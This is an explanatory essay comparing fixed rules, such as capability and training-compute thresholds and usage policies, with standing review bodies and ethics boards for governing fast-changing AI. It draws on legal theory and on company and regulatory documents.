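# Fixed rules or standing review bodies for governing fast-changing AI

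## Background: rules, standards and review bodies in AI companies

Companies that build AI models govern them mainly by writing rules in advance, such as lists of forbidden uses, and by having groups of people judge cases as they arise. Most large developers do both. Lawyers and regulators have long argued over whether to rely on fixed rules or case-by-case judgment, but AI makes the choice harder because a new model can often do things that nobody had in mind when the company last revised its rules.

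If a company tests a newly trained model and finds that it can help someone with an ordinary science degree make a known biological weapon, the company has to decide whether to release the model.

A written threshold settles most of the decision about whether to release a model in advance. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by the model-testing nonprofit METR, reproduces one that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had in place in 2025. A model reached the "High" level if it gave novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with what they could do with the tools of 2021. OpenAI committed not to deploy such a model until its safeguards had sufficiently reduced the risk. Under this procedure, testers evaluate the model and someone compares the results with the threshold. If the model has crossed it, the company withholds the model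 unless the safeguards are ready. The threshold does not cover whether the model would also speed up vaccine research.

A committee would start with the same test results and could weigh the vaccine research against the danger. Members might ask whether the testers had tried hard enough to draw out what the model can do. They might offer the model only to vetted laboratories, even if the written policy contained no such option. If something in the results bothered them, they could hold back a model that had crossed no threshold. They could also persuade themselves to release a model wrongly, and an outsider would struggle to show the mistake without a written rule to check the decision against.

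### Rules and standards

A rule sets out in advance exactly what people must or must not do. Korobkin (2000), in *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form*, gives the example of a speed limit of 65 miles per hour, where any driver who goes faster breaks the law, regardless of other facts about the journey. A standard states an aim, such as "reasonable care", and whoever applies it decides what it requires in each case. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) applies this distinction to AI regulation, with "principles" roughly taking the place of standards. For example, "AI systems should be safe and secure" is a principle, while an order to test every model under one named protocol is a rule. The paper treats the two as ends of a spectrum, and the right point on it can differ between requirements and change over time.

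OpenAI's biological threshold falls between a rule and a standard. It is fairly rule-like in that a model over the threshold needs safeguards before release, but someone still has to decide what help counts as "meaningful" and how much risk reduction is sufficient. Companies differ on how much they want to leave to this kind of judgment. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, xAI and Magic rely heavily on numerical benchmarks, while Microsoft deliberately chose qualitative thresholds because they allow flexibility while the science of risk assessment is young.

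*Rules and the Rule of Law* (Schauer, 1991) gives the standard account of why rules produce predictable kinds of error. Every rule generalises. A minimum driving age of sixteen, for example, is meant to keep irresponsible drivers off the road, but age is an imperfect proxy for responsibility. The rule forbids some harmless cases, such as careful fifteen-year-olds driving (over-inclusion), and permits some harmful ones, such as reckless adults driving (under-inclusion).

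An official could correct each error by looking past the age limit to its purpose, but an official who did that every time would be using the limit as a rule of thumb. Schauer holds that a rule exists only to the extent that people follow it even when the result is wrong by the rule's own purpose. Having a rule therefore means accepting some wrong answers, and the case for rules has to be that their benefits outweigh those errors. Schauer also allows an intermediate position, in which the official makes the best decision all things considered, including the value of having a rule.

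Schauer observes that widening a rule to cover a case it missed seems to claim more authority than narrowing it to allow an exception, at least when a police officer or a judge does it. A restaurant with a "no dogs" sign narrows its rule if it admits a guide dog and widens it if it uses the sign to turn away a bear. AI companies give themselves both powers. Under OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), the company may grant a named partner a case-by-case exception for a use that the written rule otherwise forbids. It also reserves the right to withhold access wherever it reasonably believes that this is necessary to protect its service, its users or anyone else. A company that writes its own rules can hardly exceed its authority by stretching them, but outsiders can then rely less on the text to tell what the company will do.

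A rule can also drift, meaning that its text fits its purpose less well as the world changes. The changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the safety document of the company that makes the Claude models, records a small example. The first version, from September 2023, gave specific testing instructions, including a figure of 1% of compute for drawing out a model's abilities. About thirteen months later, Anthropic replaced these instructions with more general requirements because it had found that new research could make specific methods obsolete.

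### When a command gets its content, and from whom

A standing judgment body, or review body for short, is a lasting group with a mandate to decide or advise on cases as they arise. When a command gets its content is a separate question from who supplies that content, so a review body is not the opposite of a rule.

The economic literature on rules and standards is mostly about timing. In Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, while an adjudicator gives a standard its content afterwards. The paper bases its analysis of costs on this difference. Kaplow's encyclopedia entry *General Characteristics of Rules* (2012) treats how precise a command is as separate from when it is made precise. A rule can be crude, like a speed limit, or intricate, like a tax code, and so can a court's interpretation of a standard.

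The difference between a rule and a standard doesn't depend on whether one person or twelve people decide. Schauer imagines a police officer with power to issue tickets. If told to ticket everyone who drives above 55 miles per hour and no one else, the officer mostly has to measure speeds. If told to "keep the peace", the same officer has to work out what ought to happen.

The example depends on the difference between rules that set up a decision-maker and rules that fix outcomes. A review body always needs some rules of the first kind, covering who sits on it, which cases it hears and how it proceeds. The decision-maker can be a group or a single official, and either may or may not have to apply outcome rules, which gives four combinations.

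| | Content settled before the case arises | Content supplied when the case arises |
|---|---|---|
| **One executive decides** | A manager closes the account of a customer who uses the model for real-money gambling, a use on OpenAI's list of bans | The Responsible Scaling Officer at Anthropic makes a judgement call on what the safety policy means |
| **A standing body decides** | A committee compares a test score with a published cut-off and has to refuse release above it | The board and the trust at Anthropic decide whether to approve a risk report that leans on comparisons with other companies' models |

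The committee with the cut-off is invented, but the other three cases follow from powers that the companies have written down. People arguing about "rules or boards" usually compare the top left cell with the bottom right. Those cells differ in two ways, so if a board does better than a rulebook, the reason might be its freedom to judge or the need for several people to agree.

A court typically applies a standard after the harm has occurred, whereas a company's release committee meets after the model is built but before the public has it. The committee can therefore examine the actual model and still prevent harm. This removes much of the usual worry about standards, which is that people learn too late what was expected of them. Customers still have more reason to worry, because they need to know before they build a product whether the company will allow it.

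### The documents and bodies

An acceptable-use policy, also called a usage policy, is a company's published list of what customers may and may not do with its models. OpenAI's policy bans some uses outright, such as academic dishonesty, while other provisions require judgement. For example, customers may not automate "high-stakes actions in sensitive areas" without human review, and they need the company's approval for national security uses.

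A safety framework is a document in which a company sets out what severe risks it will test for and which safeguards it will apply. Frameworks often use capability thresholds, which are described levels of model ability that trigger stated safeguards. The first framework appeared in September 2023. By December 2025, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve companies with one, nine of which used capability thresholds. All twelve had some provision for accountability, so even the companies' most rule-like documents on severe risks give people a role. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed and approved the threat models, the accounts of how a model could lead to severe harm, from which the company derived its thresholds.

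Review bodies come in several forms. An advisory ethics board is a panel, often of outsiders, whose advice the company may ignore. A board safety committee consists of company directors, and its strength depends on whether it has binding power, meaning the authority to block or require an action. A trust is a separate body that holds certain powers over the company, and the most relevant example here is Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Under the July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally make the final decision on a risk report and then inform the board and the trust. The board and the trust have to approve the report only when a decision to go ahead rests heavily on marginal risk, the argument that a model adds little to the danger that other companies' models already pose.

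### How far the documents lag

OpenAI announced one revision of its usage policies on 29 October 2025 and the next on 21 October 2026. The second revision took effect on 20 November 2026, thirty days after the announcement.

In its July 2026 policy, Anthropic commits to producing a risk report every three to six months. Unlike system cards, which describe individual models, these reports will not accompany each release. The company therefore plans for models to come out more often than its main assessments of their risk. Between reports, it adds a separate analysis when it releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than those it has already analysed.

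An unchanged document can also become harder to apply. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy was in force from May 2025 to February 2026, during which the company launched Claude Opus 4.5 and then Claude Opus 4.6. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) concluded that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the policy's threshold for automating AI research, but added that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and took assessments "more subjective than we would like". The threshold's wording had not changed, but as the models came closer to it, a question that testing had once answered fairly clearly came to depend more on judgement.

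A company can rewrite its documents more often to keep them from going out of date. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026, and changed its definition of automated research in two of the four updates after the February rewrite. But a rule that its author can revise every few weeks may not constrain the author much.

### Four tests

One way to compare these arrangements is by whether they cover new cases. A threshold for biological weapons does not cover a dangerous ability that nobody listed, whereas a review body can consider that ability if its mandate extends that far and somebody brings the case to it.

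It also matters whether a rule or review body still constrains the company when a competitor is ahead or a large customer wants something the policy forbids. For a rule, that depends partly on who can change it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose amendments to the safety policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The people whose decisions the policy limits can therefore propose loosening it, but they can't make the change alone. For a review body, it depends on who appoints and dismisses its members and whether its decisions are binding.

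Outsiders can check a company's visible conduct against a published rule more easily than they can assess deliberations held in private. But what is easiest to check may not be what outsiders most want to know. About once a year, Anthropic commissions a third-party review of whether it followed its own procedures, but this review does not assess whether its decisions were good. A separate external review of its risk reports does, though the company describes that review as an experiment and requires it only in certain circumstances.

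The last test is how quickly the arrangement settles a case and how quickly it changes course. A rule settles the cases it covers almost at once, but other cases have to wait for an amendment. A review body needs time for every case but may need no amendment. When Anthropic sends a risk report to external reviewers, it asks them to comment within thirty days.

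## The case for fixed rules

Defenders of fixed rules think four benefits outweigh the errors that rules cause. People can know in advance what they may do, each decision takes little effort, outsiders can check compliance, and a rule written in calm conditions can bind a company later, when it is under pressure from a competitor or a customer.

### Knowing in advance

Korobkin argues that under a rule, people with good legal advice can tell with reasonable certainty whether an act is legal before they do it. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that wants Congress to regulate the most capable models, describes what happens without such rules. According to ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, in June 2026 the Trump administration effectively restricted deployment of Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 temporarily.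 ARI calls this a de facto licensing scheme. A company under such a scheme has no published test to prepare for. ARI wants a clearly defined procedure for restricting or pausing a deployment, and penalties that don't depend on "political whims".

Schauer, who defends rules on other grounds, thinks that people often overstate this argument. One reason is that some standards are easy to predict. Korobkin imagines a manufacturer that wants to dump a by-product in a landfill near houses. If the law permits dumping where it is "reasonable", the manufacturer has to study the health risks, the neighbourhood and the cost of the alternatives. But if the law requires only what other firms in the business do, learning what they do is probably cheaper than learning a complex rule. An AI developer whose only duty was to match the industry's usual testing would also know roughly what it had to do, though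 the public would gain little if that testing was poor.

Rules can also be less certain than they look. According to Korobkin, a rule gradually turns into a standard if officials keep making unforeseeable exceptions. An acceptable-use policy that lets the company grant private exceptions has this weakness, at least for a customer trying to predict whether it will get one.

### Cheap decisions

Rules take more work to write than standards, because the author has to think through many situations beforehand, but less work to apply. In an invented example, a company needs 400 hours to write a rule and one hour to apply it to each case, while a standard takes 40 hours to write and ten hours per case. At 40 cases, both take 440 hours in total. Beyond that, the rule takes less time, and the gap widens with every case.

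The argument therefore applies well to acceptable-use policies. A company with millions of users repeatedly faces the same few questions, and convening a committee each time would be impractical. Decisions about releasing a new top model are much rarer and differ more from one another, so fixed rules save little effort there.

The calculation also holds only if the rule lasts. If the company in the example had to rewrite its rule from scratch every 20 cases, it would never recover the cost of writing it. Korobkin makes this point about safety devices, which get cheaper as technology improves. A rule that excuses manufacturers from fitting a certain device may be right one year and wrong the next, whereas a standard requiring all cost-justified precautions is right in both years.

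### Checking from outside

A regulator with few staff has a reason to prefer rules that are easy to check. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate AI models, restrict access to them and fine their developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A few days earlier, the unit that evaluates the models was reported to have 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A team of that size can compare a reported number with a legal limit for every model on the market, but it could probably investigate only a few models in depth.

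ARI also wants independent verification that developers meet their obligations. No private market for this work exists yet, so ARI would have the government do it at first and gradually hand it over to government-approved private firms. Clear rules would help here too, because an auditor who depends on AI companies for business has less room to be lenient about whether a figure exceeds a limit than about whether a company took "adequate" care.

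Lawmakers risk regulating whatever is easy to measure. The weaker the link between what a rule measures and the harm it is meant to prevent, the less useful the rule is.

### Binding a later decision

The argument for fixed rules that matters most for AI companies is that a rule can bind them even when they would rather it didn't. Schauer thinks a rule has to give people a reason to follow it even where doing so does not serve its purpose. Without that reason, a company that wanted to avoid a rule could do so by deciding that the rule's purpose wasn't served.

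Schauer considers the American rule against electronic surveillance without a court order, which has exceptions for certain emergencies involving national security or organised crime. In his example, a police officer whose case falls outside those exceptions is convinced that surveillance would stop a dangerous criminal and that none of the usual abuses will follow. Schauer grants that surveillance might even be the morally best choice here, but he is still reluctant to let the officer revise the rule. Officers who may set a rule aside whenever they feel sure will sometimes do so when they are wrong.

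Choosing between rules and discretion means comparing the errors each produces, weighted by how often they happen and how much harm they do. Suppose that in 100 decisions about releasing a model, a strict rule wrongly blocks ten harmless releases, and each mistake does one unit of harm, for a total of ten. Executives with discretion would correct eight of those mistakes but would also release one dangerous model that the rule would have stopped. If that model does 50 units of harm, the total under discretion is 52, and the rule is far better. If it does five, the total is seven, and discretion is better. Binding rules therefore have a much stronger case for catastrophic risks than for, say, a chatbot's tone. Schauer doesn't think the calculation always favours rules either, and has some sympathy for the view that people worry too much about officials overreaching and too little about officials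 failing to act.

Whoever writes a rule has good reason to want people to follow it every time, even though someone who correctly sees that it gives the wrong result in a particular case has good reason to break it. Under commercial pressure, an executive may struggle to tell a correct exception from a convenient one.

Schauer's argument is weaker when the company writes its own rule. Schauer says that rules work by dividing power, so they have "little or no role to play" where one decision-maker both makes and applies them. *Playing by the Rules* (Schauer, 1991) develops this theme at book length. For example, the US Constitution sets a minimum age of thirty for senators. Even if Congress came to believe that thirty-five would serve the original purpose better, it could not make that change alone. An AI company usually can change its own safety framework alone. Requiring the board to approve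 changes divides the power a little, but the board is part of the same company.

ARI reaches a similar conclusion from the companies' record. It says that over two years each of the three leading developers walked back or worked around its own safety commitments, and that no external standard prevented this. The best-known case is Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its unilateral commitment to pause. ARI's first condition for a federal law is therefore that developers must not set the safety standards alone. They would contribute expertise, but the government would have the final say and could penalise a developer that failed to evaluate and address the risks.

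ARI calls its approach "rules-based", though much of it would be what lawyers call standards, because officials would still have to judge whether safeguards were adequate and whether a model posed "substantial risks to public safety". ARI's evidence supports taking the final decision away from the companies, but it doesn't show that the law should consist of bright-line rules.

Lawmakers also come under pressure. The EU's 2026 amendments to its AI Act delayed the duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 for one group and August 2028 for another, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*. A law is harder to change than a company policy, but companies can lobby to delay it before it applies to them.

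### An example: training compute

The clearest fixed rules in AI law are thresholds for the amount of computation used to train a model. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers, or parameters, through a vast number of simple operations such as multiplications. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model belongs in its "systemic risk" category if training took more than 10^25 operations. SB 53, California's 2025 law on advanced AI, defines a "frontier model" as one that took more than 10^26, ten times as many. Exceeding either threshold brings extra duties.

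A developer can estimate the total from two facts. For an ordinary language model, it is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of data gives:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25

That model is over the European threshold and under the Californian one. The number of computer chips and the training time provide a second estimate. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, then 10,000 chips running for 30 days perform about 10^25. An inspector with the company's records can compare the two estimates, and a modest error matters only for a model close to the threshold. The developer can also do the calculation before training starts. OpenAI's biological threshold is much harder to apply because it requires a finished model and considerable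 judgement. Checking compute is harder for people without access to the records, because developers often keep these figures secret.

The weakness of a compute threshold is that compute is a proxy for what a model can do, and the relationship changes as better methods let developers reach the same ability with fewer operations. If the number needed halves every *h* years, an ability that first took *C* operations takes *C* × 2^(−*t*/*h*) after *t* years. If it halved every year, for example, an ability that took 4 × 10^25 operations in 2023 would take 10^25 in 2025 and 5 × 10^24 in 2026. By 2026, a developer could therefore build an equally dangerous model well below the European threshold.

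Developers are also using more compute, so models that are no longer remarkable cross the regulatory threshold. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the EU's threshold dated from 2023 and that tens of models would probably pass it in the coming months.

Whether a training-compute threshold should rise or fall over time depends on its purpose. A threshold meant to pick out the most advanced models has to rise as the field advances, while one meant to catch a fixed danger, such as help with making a biological weapon, has to fall as training becomes more efficient. Raising the threshold would free many ordinary models from extra duties, but it would also free some small, efficient and dangerous ones, so no single threshold can both spare the ordinary models and cover the dangerous ones.

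The Commission can change the threshold by itself through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation. In July 2025 it planned to brief member countries that September on an update, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms. By April 2026 the Commission still hadn't committed to a change, although experts and governments had urged one and its enforcement powers were due to start that August. So the EU was slow to revise the rule even though it had a fast way to do so. In California, the Department of Technology has to review the definition of a frontier model every year from 2027, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature, which has to pass them.

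### Misfires, evasion and the usual repairs

A sharp threshold treats nearly identical models differently when they fall on opposite sides of it. Developers also know exactly where to stop, so a company might end a training run just short of 10^25 operations, or improve its model in a way the rule doesn't count, such as letting it reason longer when it answers a question.

One reply is to leave a safety margin by setting the line well below the point where the danger starts. A developer that stops just short of the line then does less harm. The margin also allows for some drift. If the danger starts at four times the threshold, and the compute needed halves every year, the margin lasts two years. But a lower line also covers more models that are harmless, which is the error France and Germany complained about, and it does nothing about improvements that use no training compute.

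Broader triggers solve some of these problems. SB 53 counts the compute used for later fine-tuning and other material modifications as well as the original training run, so a developer can't avoid the threshold by splitting the work into stages. The AI Act's recitals, which explain how to read the law, also count compute used to generate synthetic training data. Broader triggers are somewhat less clear, because people can argue about which modifications are "material". The AI Act also lets the Commission designate a model below the threshold, using criteria such as the number of users. This is probably the best way to cover a small but dangerous model, but it gives an official body the power to judge the case.

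An expiry date forces somebody to reconsider a rule that no longer fits its purpose. But it also weakens the self-binding argument, since a company that dislikes a rule may only have to wait for it to expire, and the rule may lapse just when competition is fiercest. If the rule simply disappears when nobody acts, people who want it loosened can win by stalling. Having a stricter default take over on the expiry date would force them to make their case before then.

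Scheduled review avoids that problem because the old rule stays in force until someone changes it. It helps with drift only if the reviewers have the power to change the rule and the will to use it. The Commission has had that power, but California's Department of Technology will review on a schedule without being able to change the rule.

When a rule gets a case plainly wrong, the usual repair is an exception. Sunstein (1995), in *Problems with Rules*, sees virtues and pathologies in both rules and "rulelessness" and recommends choosing between them according to context. Sunstein's suggestions include accepting some rule revision as legitimate, so that officials and private citizens may soften a rule where it is too rigid, and preferring rules that allocate rights without fixing outcomes. With tradable pollution permits, for example, the law can cap total pollution and let firms decide who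 pollutes. This approach suits harms that add up across many firms better than a danger that could come from a single model.

Schauer describes a tighter way to handle exceptions, which American law often seems to follow. Officials treat the rule as a strong presumption, applying it even when the result is somewhat wrong and departing from it only for a very strong reason. They look quickly for such a reason and don't reopen the whole question each time. The European threshold works somewhat like this, because a developer may argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk despite crossing the threshold. Bertuzzi reported that experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio have supported adding a rebuttal mechanism along with a new threshold. Rebuttals can reduce over-inclusion, but they can't catch a dangerous model below the threshold, because its developer has no reason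 to come forward.

All these repairs also assume that somebody has already identified the danger. If a model is harmful in a way that has little to do with how much compute went into it, a wider margin around 10^25 won't help, and the next scheduled review could be a year away.

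## The case for standing judgment bodies

People who favour review bodies start from the cases that a rule's drafters didn't foresee. However carefully a company writes its policy, it will get requests that the wording doesn't settle, and somebody will have to decide them. The company can leave each decision to whoever is handling the account, or it can choose people in advance and give them a procedure.

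### Why wording runs out

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the best-known version of this argument in 1958. His example, reproduced in Harvard's *Legal Theory*, is a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers cars, but people could argue about whether it covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars and aeroplanes. Hart concluded that general words have a core of settled meaning, without which nobody could communicate, surrounded by "a penumbra of debatable cases".

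More careful definitions help only up to a point. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law*, Hart notes that rules of interpretation also consist of general words, which people must interpret too. The deeper problem is that lawmakers can't know every combination of facts the future will bring, so they haven't fully decided what they want. Suppose a rule bans vehicles from a park, and a child brings an electric toy car. By banning vehicles, the lawmakers decided that quiet matters more than driving. They never decided whether quiet matters more than children's play, because the question hadn't come up, so no one can find their answer by studying the word "vehicle".

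The lawmakers could adopt a rigid definition that either includes or excludes toy cars. Hart objects that this would settle future cases "in the dark", before anyone knew what was at stake. An AI company faces the same choice. Suppose it banned "medical advice" when its models could only chat, and a customer now wants an agent to read patients' test results and move urgent appointments forward. The company could read "advice" broadly or narrowly to get an answer, but it would still have to decide whether it wants models to do this.

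Lon Fuller, Hart's opponent in the 1958 debate, went further, arguing that the language of a rule can never settle a case by itself, as Schauer (2008) recounts in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*. His counterexample was a working military truck that local people want to mount on a pedestal as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle by any ordinary definition, yet it wouldn't disturb anyone's peace. The argument for review bodies doesn't depend on Fuller's claim, because it requires only that some cases fall outside the settled core.

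Hart also thought that rules work well where one feature of an act nearly always outweighs everything else. A rule against killing needs few exceptions, such as self-defence, and lawmakers can describe them fairly simply. A ban on helping people build biological weapons is probably similar, at least where the purpose is obvious. Where the important facts vary more, a legislature can, on Hart's account, set a general standard, such as a "safe system" of work, and leave a specialised body to say what it requires in each industry. That body can investigate the industry and hear arguments before it decides, and penalties can wait until it has decided.

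### Weighing the facts of a case

Microsoft's *Put responsible AI frameworks in action* describes a law enforcement agency's request to use face recognition for traffic stops, checking people into prison and verifying prisoners' identities as they moved around inside. A single rule on police face recognition would have worked badly here, because it would probably have allowed or forbidden all three uses.

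The company's Sensitive Uses Working Group, an expert panel, decided the two cases differently. It refused the use in traffic stops because the technology wasn't mature enough to limit the harm from mistakes, which could include wrongful arrest. It supported a trial in the prison, provided that people kept control of the system and that the customer trained its staff and came back to Microsoft before using the system for anything else. Someone could now write a rule that treats roadsides and prisons differently, but they would first have to know why the difference mattered.

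Microsoft sends a project to a review panel if its use or misuse could cause serious injury, affect someone's legal position or life opportunities, or restrict human rights. According to *Aether Committee*, a history of the company's AI ethics committee, a working group proposed these criteria in 2017 and they have hardly changed since. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* counts more than 450 submissions between July 2025 and June 2026, over 30% of them about agents or other software that acts with some autonomy. The panel could therefore review much newer technology under the 2017 criteria without a policy amendment, whereas a list of risky products from that year would have needed many additions.

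These figures come from Microsoft and measure how much work the programme did. They don't show how many projects it stopped or whether it judged them well. Reviews led the company to decline or limit some customer engagements, according to the history, which gives no number.

### How decisions become rules

A standing body would be hard to predict if it decided every case from scratch, so its supporters want it to build on its earlier decisions. Hart compares precedent with teaching by example. A father could tell his son that every man must take off his hat in church, or he could take off his own hat and tell the boy to watch. A boy who only watches has to work out whether he must use the same hand as his father and whether he must also put his hat under the seat.

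Courts have a similar problem with earlier rulings, which they can narrow by finding a relevant difference in the new case or widen by dropping a restriction. Even so, Hart thought that English courts had used precedent to produce many rules as definite as any in a statute.

*Uncertainty, Chaos, and the Torts Process* (Johnston, 1991) summarises the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes's account of how a general legal standard becomes a specific rule. Judges first let juries decide a certain kind of accident case under the general duty to take care. After seeing enough verdicts, the judges learned which precautions people ought to take and began directing the result themselves. The resulting rule was based on experience with real accidents.

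Google's *The AI Principles Review Process* likewise describes reviewers applying precedents much as courts do, with new decisions able to become precedents. Its example is the company's approach to facial recognition. Six months into the programme, Google had reported more than 100 reviews and a decision to hold off on offering a general-purpose facial recognition service until it had worked through technical and policy questions.

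Precedents don't always become rules, however. Johnston argues that the law alternates between rules and case-by-case balancing, rather than becoming more detailed and certain as Holmes expected. A company that wants rules from its review body probably has to assign someone to collect the body's decisions and draft rules from them. Microsoft's Emerging Technologies programme, launched in 2025, does a version of this. It gives teams early guidance on risks that formal policy may not yet cover, such as those of agents that operate computers, which can then inform the company's written requirements.

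### Five design choices

Hart wrote much more about why officials need judgement than about how to organise it. Nicola Lacey, Hart's biographer, observes in *The Path Not Taken* (2013) that Hart stressed the importance of institutions in a 1956 essay but never fully developed the idea. *How to design an AI ethics board*, by Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, divides the design of a board for an AI company into five choices and assesses each by how it affects the board's ability to reduce risk, above all threats to people's lives and safety.

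The company first has to decide what the board is for. The paper discusses six possible responsibilities, and a board could have several.

| Responsibility | How it could reduce risk | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Advise the company's directors | Members argue against dangerous research priorities, partnerships or deals | The directors may care more about profit, and the ethics board usually can't compel them |
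| Oversee releases and publications | Members step in before a model or a hazardous finding becomes public | They need expertise, resources and preferably binding power |
| Support risk assessments | Members spot missing hazards or commission outside tests | Other teams may check less carefully because they rely on the board |
| Review how the company manages risk | Members find procedures that work only on paper | The work takes time and unusual skills, and adds less if the company has good internal auditors |
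| Interpret ethics principles | Members decide what a vague principle requires in a real case | The work achieves little if the principles are mainly publicity |
| Receive whistleblowers' reports | Members pass on a safety flaw that a manager wants to ignore | Staff have to trust the board, and a badly handled report could make things worse |

The second choice is legal structure. An external board is a separate organisation, such as a nonprofit, with a contract to serve the company. It is more independent and can hold the company to the contract, but it depends heavily on the company for information. Employees on an internal board know whom to ask and how the company works. An external board can get some of that knowledge by sending members to sit in on research teams' meetings. But management can disband an internal board, and its members have less protection if they oppose a profitable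 launch.

Who sits on a review board affects its independence and competence. The company's directors can appoint the first members themselves or set up a formation committee with more time and expertise, which Schuett and colleagues think will often be wiser. If the review board then chooses its own new members, the company has less chance to gradually change the board's direction. Schuett and colleagues would allow a member to be removed only by a special majority and for a special reason, such as breaking the code of conduct, and never because of how the member decided a case.

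Most boards have between 10 and 20 members. A larger board can take more cases and draw on more kinds of knowledge, while a smaller one reaches agreement more easily but is more affected by one member's conflict of interest. A board is also limited by how much time its members have. The ethics board at Axon, a maker of police equipment, had two official meetings a year, with other contact in between. Members with that schedule could hardly examine each new model in depth. Full-time members could, but they would need proper salaries and companies would struggle to recruit them.

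A board's voting procedure can change its decisions. On a board of ten, a majority of all members is six votes, but if only a majority of those present is required and seven attend, four votes are enough. Schuett and colleagues warn that a high voting threshold or quorum can bias a board towards inaction. How dangerous that is depends on what happens when the board makes no decision. If the company may launch a product unless the board objects, deadlock allows the launch, but if the company needs the board's approval, deadlock prevents it. A board that can meet only when the company asks also can't respond properly to an emergency.

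The company also has to decide whether the board's decisions bind it. A contract can make an external board's decisions legally enforceable, although the worst legal consequence of ignoring them is liability for breach of contract. The contract may also let the company's directors override a decision, perhaps by the same voting majority as the ethics board. An internal board's decisions are very hard to make legally binding, but its members can still publish their views or resign, and employees or shareholders may then pressure the company. Schuett and colleagues think binding boards are likely to be more effective, but they expect many companies to resist them. When they wrote in 2023, the only binding ethics board was Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews decisions about content on Facebook and Instagram.

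Finally, a board needs money, information and sometimes outside experts. A company that pays the board directly can use the money as leverage, so Schuett and colleagues prefer indirect funding, such as a trust funded several years in advance. The company can also withhold facts, send them late or bury them in long documents. Managers' reports may be too positive and whistleblowers' reports too negative, so members should compare several sources. Outside auditors can help, but they add little if the company has already hired someone to do the same audit.

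Schuett and colleagues describe ethics boards only as an extra layer of defence that mostly supports or duplicates work done elsewhere. Hart's argument doesn't by itself justify a stronger claim, because a chief executive could also decide the cases that a rule leaves open. The case for a standing body depends on its members being more independent, better informed or more consistent than the executive, and the five choices largely determine whether they are.

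### A request outside the policy

Suppose a charity runs a crisis line where callers wait up to 25 minutes at night. It wants to use a model to analyze each caller's recorded first words and move the people in most danger to the front of the queue. The AI company's policy bans medical diagnosis without a clinician but doesn't mention deciding who gets help first.

The request reaches the review body only if somebody sends it there. A salesperson might treat the system as ordinary call-centre software, particularly if the charity calls it "call routing" and the salesperson earns a commission. Training and broad criteria reduce this risk. Under the rules in Microsoft's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, for example, staff must notify the company's Office of Responsible AI about uses that could affect people's life opportunities, physical safety or human rights. But nobody can tell from the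 number of submissions how many cases staff failed to submit.

The body's staff then ask how well the model works. In a test on old recordings, it flags 45 of the 50 calls that experienced volunteers considered urgent, or 90%. It missed four of the ten callers who spoke English as a second language, but only one of the other 40. If the sales team passes on the 90% figure without this breakdown, the members won't know that the model missed 40% of the urgent callers who spoke English as a second language. They also need to know how callers fare under the present queue, since that is the alternative.

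When the members meet, they have to decide whether some callers should wait longer so that people in greater danger can wait less, a question nobody considered when writing the policy. They might invite a specialist in suicide prevention. The meeting can fail if nobody present understands crisis lines, if too few members attend for a valid vote, or if the company has already promised the charity a starting date.

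Suppose the review body approves a three-month trial of the model with conditions. No caller may wait longer than the current maximum of 25 minutes, a volunteer must listen to any recording the model can't interpret reliably, and the charity must report every urgent call the model missed. A ban would have given up the model's benefit, while unconditional approval would have left some callers worse off. But the conditions are useful only if somebody checks them, and executives might drop the most expensive one if the body's decision is only advisory.

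The body then publishes its reasons. A few months later, an ambulance service asks to sort emergency calls in the same way. If the body published only the word "approved", the ambulance service can't tell whether the approval depended on the limit on waiting times, the volunteers or the small scale of the trial. Reasons that identify the important facts help the next customer prepare a better request. They can also mislead, if members write them afterwards to justify a decision that the company made on commercial grounds. After several similar cases, the company might know enough to add the waiting-time limit and the human check to its usage policy.

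### Objections and what the replies require

Critics of discretion worry that it is arbitrary. Johnston quotes the economist Friedrich Hayek, who blamed vague legal formulas for growing arbitrariness, uncertainty and disrespect for the law. Shaw explains in *H. L. A. Hart's Lost Essay* that Hart, however, saw discretion as reasoned and constrained decision-making, somewhere between arbitrary choice and applying a definite rule. Legal scholars at Harvard in the same period thought judges could earn trust partly by explaining their reasoning in writing.

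A review body can publish its reasons and commit to either following earlier decisions or explaining what is different about the new case. The company then has to let outsiders read criticism of its products, with only real secrets removed, and accept that refusing a small customer may later count against a much larger one. Google's *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021) reports that, after a prominent researcher left, the company changed its reviews of research papers and other research to make them more consistent and transparent.

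Consistency can also make a body slow to change its mind. Giving careful reasons for each decision helps, because the reasons record which facts the decision rested on. Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech* reports that Microsoft refused a Californian police department's request for real-time facial recognition on patrol as "premature". That reason would justify reconsidering the decision if the technology improved, but not if the contract became more valuable.

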